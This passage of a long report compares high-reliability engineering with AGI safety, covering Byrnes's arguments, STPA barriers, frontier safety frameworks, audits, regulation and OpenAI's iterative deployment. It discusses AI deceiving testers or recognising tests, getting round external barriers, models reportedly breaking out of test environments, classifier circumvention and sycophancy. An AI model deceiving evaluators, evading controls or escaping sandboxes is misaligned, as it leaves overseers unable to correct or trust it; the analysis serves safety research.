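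One of their AI examples is a program that American health services used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. But less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias. A better neural network would have predicted costs more accurately but still underestimated those needs.

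Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety staff, records of who decided what, proper study of near misses, and rewards for employees who habitually look for problems. A company can do all of this without understanding how its neural networks work. These recommendations are the strongest part of the case against the novelty claim, because no feature of AI makes them unsuitable.

Their argument is weaker when they reject the whole question of existential risk. They say it is speculation about hypothetical inventions that distracts from real systems, and they quote Ahmed and colleagues on the community's refusal to engage with work outside its own boundaries. Attention is limited, so the complaint about distraction is fair. But the fact that a machine is still hypothetical is not evidence that it would be safe, and safety engineers look for hazards before anyone has been hurt, preferably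 before anyone has built the machine.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes's *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is the most careful reply to Achiam. Byrnes is a physicist who has worked full-time on AGI safety since 2021. Before that, he spent about five years at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early designs himself and does not claim expertise in high-reliability engineering.

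Byrnes explains what his colleagues had to know about a device. They knew exactly what it should do in every situation that mattered and what conditions it would face, such as heat, vibration and radiation. They also understood how it worked well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts, including the chance that some of them would fail.

They then tested the device to check their understanding of it. If engineers predict that a part will bend by one millimetre and it bends by two, the part may still pass the test, but they have learned that their model is wrong. With enough of these checks, they can trust the model in conditions they cannot reproduce. The solar instrument worked the first time, though nobody could have tested it inside the sun's atmosphere.

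Byrnes then asks how anyone would do this for an AGI told to earn $250 billion by founding and running a company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because nobody had yet thought of one. The AGI would likewise do work that nobody can now imagine, with methods that do not yet exist, in a world that may have changed a great deal. It would also make decisions far too quickly for people to check. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out for itself what to do, and that same ability makes a detailed specification impossible.

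But Byrnes still considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum for getting AGI right the first time. AGIs might one day have a chance to take power permanently, and they would have to behave well on that first occasion, just as the solar instrument had to work on arrival. He suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives rather than its actions, but admits that he doesn't know how to write one or test for it. He adds that the companies developing AGI seem to lack the ability, the culture, the time and mostly even the desire to work this way. He thinks Achiam should have directed the charge at OpenAI, where Achiam was head of mission alignment when Byrnes replied, and at its competitors.

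This novelty claim is credible by the standards that apply to other fields. Byrnes names the assumptions that fail, and he knows the older method well enough to describe what it would need. Yudkowsky and others made similar arguments years before there was any prospect of regulating AI companies, so they did not invent them to escape regulation. Like most of the biologists at Asilomar, Byrnes treats novelty as a reason for more caution.

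Byrnes argues that even if AI improves gradually, developers can't ensure safety by correcting each version before they build the next. He compares the problem to one from the Manhattan Project, where some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Testing gradually larger bombs could not have reassured them, because the next bomb might still have been large enough to ignite it. The scientists resolved the question by calculation, which they could do because they understood the physics. No comparable theory predicts what an AI will do once it has much more power than it had in any test.

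Developers can learn from a weak AI that deceives its testers, so the comparison is wrong to assume that smaller systems give no useful warning. Byrnes needs only the more modest claim that some dangerous behaviour will first appear when an AI has a real opportunity, and that developers cannot safely create that opportunity in a test.

A reader who broadly agreed with Byrnes about AGI gave two reasons why others might not. AI companies already write long specifications of how their chatbots should respond to requests for medical advice or help with weapons, much as Achiam wanted. Many people also trust current trends more than arguments that the future will be different. Another reader argued that companies could make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks even if they couldn't solve everything. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still crash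 in cold rain. He believes language models can become very reliable in familiar situations, but notes that people have always found ways to make them break their rules.

### Specifying what must not happen

Safety engineers have a better objection, which is that they only need to know which outcomes are unacceptable, not everything a system should do. For example, the owner of an AGI could let it run the business in any way that broke no laws and hurt nobody.

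One of Byrnes's readers recommended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method Leveson developed for this purpose. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system and look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances. Finally, they work out what might cause such a command and add constraints to prevent it or make it harmless.

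Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's computers. The loss to prevent is the destruction of customers' records, and the hazard is that the agent can delete records that have no backup. A deletion is dangerous if the agent orders it before the backup is complete. Engineers could add a separate program that blocks every deletion until it confirms that a backup exists. They would not have to predict how the agent will do its job, or whether an error, a hacker or a bad goal would lead it to order a deletion.

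In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Shalaleh Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon tried STPA, a hazard analysis method, on three kinds of AI, including one that generates content. They found that its main steps worked with a few adaptations. Trials like this are the best available evidence on whether a method fits. This one counts against the claim that hazard analysis cannot apply to AI, though it did not include an AI that was trying to defeat the analysis.

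Byrnes had expected this objection. He argues that if developers want an AGI to obey the letter of a list of prohibitions, a clever one will find gaps that let it finish its job, however long the list is. If they want it to obey the spirit, they don't need a list, because "Don't do bad things" would work as well. Nobody knows how to make an AI follow either instruction and be as confident in the result as engineers are in a bridge.

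This answers Achiam's proposal for a long document, but not the whole objection. Byrnes assumes that the AI itself has to obey the prohibition, but the program that guards the backups works whether or not the AI cooperates. The Anderson panel's reference monitor was based on the same idea, since it had to work against hostile programs whose behaviour nobody could specify.

Such a barrier works only under two conditions. First, the designers must be able to describe the forbidden outcome in terms that a machine or a person can check, which is possible for "deletes a record without a backup" but not for "manipulates its owner" or "gains too much power". Second, the AI must be unable to get round the barrier, which is harder to ensure if it writes the company's software or can persuade an employee to switch the barrier off. The reader who suggested STPA gave the example of keeping a device out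 of thunderstorms, but a capable AI, unlike lightning, might look for gaps in the rules.

Another reader suggested running many AIs and having them check one another, the way engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But copies of one model have the same training and so the same flaws, so they could all fail together, much as one faulty gauge could disable both controls on the pressure vessel. Unlike faulty valves, AIs that pursue the same bad goal might also help one another.

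The objection therefore holds for AI with limited powers and a well-understood job, and weakens as developers give a system more freedom. Khlaaf reached a similar view from the engineering side. She accepted that fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis do not suit AI, because they assume that parts fail at random. She also thought that a general model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without a defined set of operating conditions. She proposed stating those conditions, as developers of self-driving cars do when they limit a car to certain roads and weather.

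So Khlaaf, Dobbe and Byrnes largely agree that nobody can now show that an unrestricted general-purpose AI is safe. Khlaaf and Dobbe would therefore restrict its use. Byrnes expects that the enormous profits from an unrestricted AI will lead somebody to build one anyway, and wants researchers to find out how to make it safe first.

### Engineers who know both fields

In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025), a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer tried to apply the older methods to AI. The engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI that is smarter than people, because there are no historical data and no detailed models of cause and effect. But some concepts from traditional risk assessment still helped.

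Ordinary industrial practice distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. AI developers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If the model deceives them, the failure is evident. But if they then train it to pass that test, it may learn to recognise tests and deceive people only outside them. The failure would then be hidden, and the developers would have less chance of learning from it before it does harm. This distinction gives a technical reason to doubt that trial and error will be enough.

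Another is the risk matrix, a grid on which engineers plot how likely an event is against how bad it would be. The engineer estimates that a well-run American oil company accepts at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that any one hazard will kill somebody. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Five per cent is about 17,000 times the limit given by the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he would have left the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been higher than three in a million.

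These comparisons are rough, because the survey figure is a collection of opinions about the whole field over a long period, not a measured annual risk from one plant. But the figure would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for the risk to meet Compton's standard. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. From a starting risk of five per cent, the best case is one in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit.

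The engineer also asks for an estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains after all the planned precautions. Industrial managers routinely get such estimates, but as far as the engineer knew, no leading AI company had published one. The estimate would be very uncertain, and Leveson's doubts about probabilistic risk assessment would apply to it even more strongly. A company could still explain what risk it believes it is accepting on everyone's behalf, and why.

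A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines blames both safety professionals and AI safety researchers for the distance between their fields. Many safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is, or refuse to take AI risk seriously. Many AI safety researchers correctly see that the old methods do not transfer cleanly to AI, but then discard the safety field's knowledge of independent review, competence and authority to stop a project. The two groups sometimes study the same problem without noticing. For example, engineers who write rules for an autonomous vehicle learn to ask how it could follow an instruction in the most literal and least helpful way, a failure that AI researchers call specification gaming.

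Interviews suggest that some people in the AI industry were open to the older methods. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues, including Kroll and Smart, asked 30 practitioners how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of STPA and failure mode and effects analysis. The researchers concluded that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be difficult to fit into such a fast-moving industry. These were first reactions from a small group, and the questions were not about AGI, but they suggest that haste was an obstacle, at least for people who had no strong objection to the methods.

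### Facts and loyalties

Much of this dispute is about facts. People can honestly disagree about whether companies will soon let AI run whole businesses, whether tests will reveal dangerous behaviour, and whether outside barriers can contain a system that looks for ways round them. Those who expect AI to remain a component in a larger system, with people in charge, have good reason to agree with Dobbe, while those who expect it to act for years without supervision have good reason to agree with Byrnes.

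Some participants in this debate admit the limits of their own disciplines, a sign that the argument is about facts. Khlaaf concedes that two of the best-known engineering techniques do not suit AI, and Byrnes that his own field has nothing as good as the engineering he describes. The former ExxonMobil engineer concedes both points.

Loyalty to a discipline explains other parts of the dispute better. The researchers whose reasons Krueger reported said that they were busy, didn't know how to write such papers and already worked with the people they wanted to talk to, not that outside reviewers had nothing to teach them. Kroll and colleagues dismiss existential risk partly because of the movement that promotes it, although a claim can be true whoever promotes it. The argument over what to call AI safety is also a contest over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense, because grants and invitations to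 advise governments go to people recognised as experts.

Loyalty also makes it easier to stretch a sound argument too far. Byrnes's reasons apply to specifying and testing a system that can invent its own methods. They don't justify going without near-miss reports, independent safety staff or a hazard analysis of the AI agents that companies already sell. Critics also go too far when they conclude from the value of these practices that AGI poses no new problem.

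Researchers could settle some of the factual questions by experiment. A team of safety engineers could use STPA to design barriers around an AI agent, and a second team could train the agent to get past them in a sealed test environment. If the barriers failed, the engineers would learn which assumption was wrong. If the barriers held as the agents became more capable, Byrnes's critics would have a much stronger case, though the test would not show how an AI would behave with a real chance to escape.

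## AI companies' safety frameworks compared with standard risk management

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, even though researchers still disagree about whether safety engineering applies to AGI. They explain how they will decide in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to publish one. By late 2025, twelve had kept that promise and six had not.

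### From capability to safeguard

A safety framework is mainly a company's promise to test its models for specific dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if a model has them. Most companies make such promises for two to four kinds of catastrophe, such as those involving biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has four such thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic's main safeguard at this level is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from these checks and pays outsiders to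 look for ways round them. It also guards the model against theft, because a thief could run it without the classifiers.

The tests are often inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models already passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not prove that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold.

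Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, a normal year brings a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3), and a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Working out how much of any speed-up comes from automation is much harder than this calculation. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that it had been difficult to put into practice.

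Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, use confidential data to check the company's August 2026 assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

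In older industries, safety standards often limit the risk itself, which depends on how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. Aircraft designers, for example, have to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is likely to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that a model's capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether they succeed in the other steps of an attack.

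An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that 50 people a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that a filter stops 49 of them. The other person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that kills 10,000 people, and would have had almost no chance without the model. The yearly chance of such an attack is:

50 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000

Suppose also that society will tolerate a yearly chance of only 1 in 100,000. The risk is then 100 times too high. The filter would have to miss only one attempt in 5,000, instead of one in 50, to meet the limit.

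A capability threshold cannot supply that figure. The model can help novices make a weapon, so it has crossed the threshold and needs a filter, but the threshold leaves open how good the filter has to be. It also gives the same result when the circumstances change:

| Situation | People who get the model's help | Yearly chance of an attack | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release with the filter | 1 a year | 1 in 1,000 | Crossed |
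| The same, but ten times as many people try | 10 a year | About 1 in 100 | Crossed |
| Release only to vetted laboratories, with no filter | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100,000 | Crossed |

The best argument for capability thresholds is that a company can test its model but cannot count would-be terrorists. If the chance of success for someone who gets help could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the risk in the first row could be 1,000 times too high or just acceptable. But capability thresholds also leave a lot to judgement, as Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests shows. A company can also use even a rough calculation to work out which figures matter most and how good its filter would have to be under each assumption.

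### Twelve frameworks against the standard cycle

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that promotes risk management for AI, published grades for the twelve frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 per cent, for a practice the company did not mention, to 100 per cent, for one it described in exemplary detail. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may" do something.

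| Part of risk management | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best answer any company gave on each criterion. Anthropic came first overall with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 per cent, and Cohere last.

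In the ISO cycle, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. None of the twelve companies had stated this as a combination of probability and harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI set a level for misuse at more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of such an event it would accept. Almost none of the companies described asking outsiders or the public what level of risk was tolerable.

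The companies listed familiar dangers such as biological weapons, but none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of hazard, which is the purpose of a HAZOP study. Meta and xAI came closest to conventional hazard analysis. Meta published scenarios for each catastrophe it wanted to prevent, and xAI set out five steps needed to make a biological or chemical weapon.

Capability tests have largely replaced risk analysis. Eight companies defined their thresholds almost entirely in vague terms, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. Ten companies paid little or no attention to changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. In the invented example, those ten would have missed the tenfold rise in the number of people trying to make a weapon.

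No company set a measurable standard for its filters, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through. Controls against AI escaping human control were the weakest, with a median score of 6 per cent. Most companies offered research plans instead of safeguards. Filters also leave the hazard in place, because the model still contains the dangerous knowledge. System safety engineers would first ask whether the company could build the model without that knowledge.

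The last step is to check that controls work. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Stelling and colleagues had given Anthropic the highest of the twelve scores for treating risks, but they graded published documents, not conduct, so their method could not have detected the failure. They acknowledge that a company with good habits and a short document may score badly, and that a company may break its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised.

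Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, which covered whether awareness of risk was part of employees' daily work. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, partly for regular safety drills and for interviewing engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic got 50 per cent for compulsory information security training, which suggests that the standard was not very demanding. The low scores show that most companies had written little about safety culture, but they don't show whether employees felt free to raise concerns.

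The benchmark also deserves some caution, because SaferAI's researchers developed it and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, but the governance scores are hard to excuse on those grounds. Seven companies did not mention internal audit, and eight had no senior executive responsible for risk. Banks and nuclear operators have had both for decades, and neither practice requires anyone to understand how a neural network works. The difficulty of measuring AI risk may explain why even the best risk analysis scored poorly, but not why most companies had not copied ordinary management practices that a few of their competitors already used.

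### Methods from computer security

AI companies have borrowed more readily from computer security. They use bug bounties, threat modelling and red teams, which descend from the Air Force's tiger teams. Google DeepMind also ties its thresholds to a scale that the RAND Corporation devised for how well AI models are protected against theft.

These methods suit AI because they assume an opponent who looks for gaps. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that would find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

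Red teaming can find flaws but doesn't show how many are left, a weakness the Anderson panel saw in 1972. To be 95 per cent confident that the filter in the example misses no more than one attempt in 5,000, testers would need about 15,000 independent attempts, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result would hold only if real attackers behaved like the testers. A company can patch a model that runs on its own computers within hours, but it can't patch a stolen copy.

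### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's original policy contained a stronger promise than the present one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. One of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023 recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a main purpose of such promises was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

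Anthropic had already loosened some details of its framework. In October 2024 it lengthened the normal interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing had left too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, saying that nobody yet knew how large it should be. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to cover theft by sophisticated insiders.

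The revision of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said it could not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It replaced many fixed requirements with public goals that it would grade itself against. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including an assessment of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

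Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade others that a threshold had been crossed, the American government had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. For the third, it cited RAND's judgement that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

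Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. The policy allows but does not require a pause in other situations, including the hardest one, a close race against careless rivals.

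OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's earlier policy had contained a similar exception. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses tie a company's standards to its competitors' behaviour instead of to the level of risk.

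In the invented example, if a rival offers an equally capable model with no filter, all 50 people can get help from it, and the yearly chance of an attack rises to about 1 in 20. The first company could then remove its own filter and add almost nothing to the risk. But the total risk is now about 5,000 times the tolerable level, and every company can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Anthropic limits its use of this argument by requiring itself to acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, and by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the comparison with competitors.

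Anthropic still held models back after dropping its old promise. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause did not apply to development. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies had to slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic's decision is some evidence that managers can put safety before an immediate launch without a rule that forces them to, although they can also end measures they adopt voluntarily.

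### Risk models and safety cases

Some researchers want AI companies to adopt the older methods directly. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They propose that AI developers map each path from a hazard to a harm, using tools such as fault trees and STPA, and then estimate the probability and severity of each step. Independent experts would audit the result, and a regulator would compare it with a limit set in advance.

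Mapping the paths to harm works well for AI too, as the scenarios from Meta and xAI show. Putting numbers on those paths is harder, because AI has no long accident record. The nuclear industry also had few accidents to count when it began using probabilistic risk assessment, but it could combine figures for how often valves and pumps failed. An AI model has no comparable parts, because developers train it instead of assembling it from components they understand. Its attackers also change their methods. Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts for structured estimates, checking how accurate those experts usually are, and stating the uncertainty openly. That is better than using a number without a source, but AECL's unexplained figures for the Therac-25 show that precise-looking estimates can easily give false confidence.

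AI incidents are beginning to provide some data. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their models also went beyond their intended limits. Companies could study such cases as airlines study near misses. But they replace their models every few months, so they may learn little about a new model from an earlier one's mistakes.

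Safety cases are attractive for AI because they don't require a failure rate for every part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains something close to a safety case. It uses a series of numbered claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. It grades these claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so a reader cannot compare the result with a numerical limit.

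The report claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the current ones, but each alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are independent. But if models can tell when someone is testing them, several lines could be wrong for the same reason, like the two pressure controls set with one faulty gauge. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

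Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have long worked on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worried that AI developers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly and had not explained what risks were tolerable. They also thought that developers lacked a theory for inferring a model's future behaviour from tests. Critical systems need confidence several orders of magnitude higher than everyday ones, and they argued that everyday methods cannot provide it. They still recommended structured arguments for AI, as long as developers made them much more rigorous.

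In March 2026 Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan made a related criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They found significant limitations in alignment researchers' sketches of safety cases, even though these drew on the older industries' work. To show what established practice could add, they developed a safety case about a model that might deceive its makers and help people build weapons.

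These critics accept the basic idea of a safety case. But a conventional safety case relies on a defined use, an agreed level of tolerable risk and a well-understood design, none of which a general-purpose model has. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because it is meant to defend a conclusion rather than search for every way harm could occur.

### Outside audits

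An argument written by the company that wants to sell the model needs an independent check. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a system for such checks in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would get secure access to confidential information, because published documents leave out too much. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could detect deception.

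METR's work with Anthropic shows that outside review in AI has progressed far enough for an auditor to publish an unfavorable conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding that the risk from automated R&D was very low. But in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, though it removed nothing.

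In a deeper investigation the next month, METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster, which is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one. The redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an accountant who has seen a company's books. Unlike accountants, however, who work to common standards and answer to regulators, AI auditors so far negotiate their terms with each company.

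Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. People within the company's governance decide whether each condition is met, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

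On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord that called for four layers of control. As Mascellino describes them, a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Banks have long used a similar arrangement. The accord addresses gaps found by SaferAI, which had given three of the six signatories a score of zero on internal audit. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

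### Who can compel the companies?

In established industries, a regulator usually decides how much risk is tolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the highest risk an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. No government has set a comparable limit for AI catastrophes.

The European Union comes closest to requiring the standard cycle. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework, model the risks and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. The company still chooses that level but must justify it to a regulator. The act gives the European Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine companies up to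 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to a million dollars each time they violate it. This gives legal force to promises that were voluntary. But a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic now covers legal requirements in a separate compliance document, which leaves it free to revise its more ambitious voluntary policy.

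Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei has also called for legislation, with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI progress. A rule binding all companies would remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic gave as a reason for weakening its own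 promises.

Liability could put pressure on AI companies even without a regulator, as it did on American factory owners after 1911. American courts have not settled when an AI model counts as a product, or how far its developer is responsible for what a user does with it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In Europe, a new directive extends strict product liability to software, including AI, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability may give companies a good reason to prevent ordinary injuries. It is less suited to catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its assets, just as some steamboat owners had no money to pay the victims of explosions.

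## OpenAI in 2026: trial and error, pace and staffing

Published frameworks show what AI companies promise, but not how their staff work when a launch is close. In 2026, incidents, resignations and public statements gave outsiders an unusually clear view of how staff worked at OpenAI. The company had long held that it could learn much of what it needed to know about safety by releasing its systems. In October, the man who led the drafting of its safety framework resigned and argued that this approach had become too dangerous.

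### Why OpenAI releases in steps

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases AI systems in steps and improves its safeguards as problems appear. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said that it worked to prevent foreseeable harm before a release, but that nobody could predict every way people would use or abuse a system. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, added that ideas which seem right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. OpenAI therefore wanted to release weaker systems first, to avoid having only one chance to get a powerful system right. It also wanted to give governments and the public time to adapt.

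The argument depends on AI improving gradually. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. A company that expects a jump should practise for it by treating even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for almost nine months. It later saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, studying the current system while people use it is the best way to learn how to make the next one safe.

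Some of OpenAI's best evidence comes from GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. According to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared for people to produce misleading political content. The abuse it then faced included racist role-play and advertisements for dubious medical products, which had been much less prominent in its risk assessments. OpenAI learned from real users that its pre-release analysis had ranked the hazards badly.

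A more ambiguous example came in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, the kind of quick correction that iterative deployment is meant to allow. But in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the launch. OpenAI had overruled this warning because the results of trials with users looked good.

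### Robinson's objection

David Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that the time for trial and error was over, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports.

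Robinson argued that looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale was growing as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes both statements. The second matters more, because a company can get steadily better at fixing problems and still do more harm each year. Suppose that OpenAI halved its number of failures every year while growing capability tripled the damage from each one:

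| Year | Failures | Damage from each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 18 |

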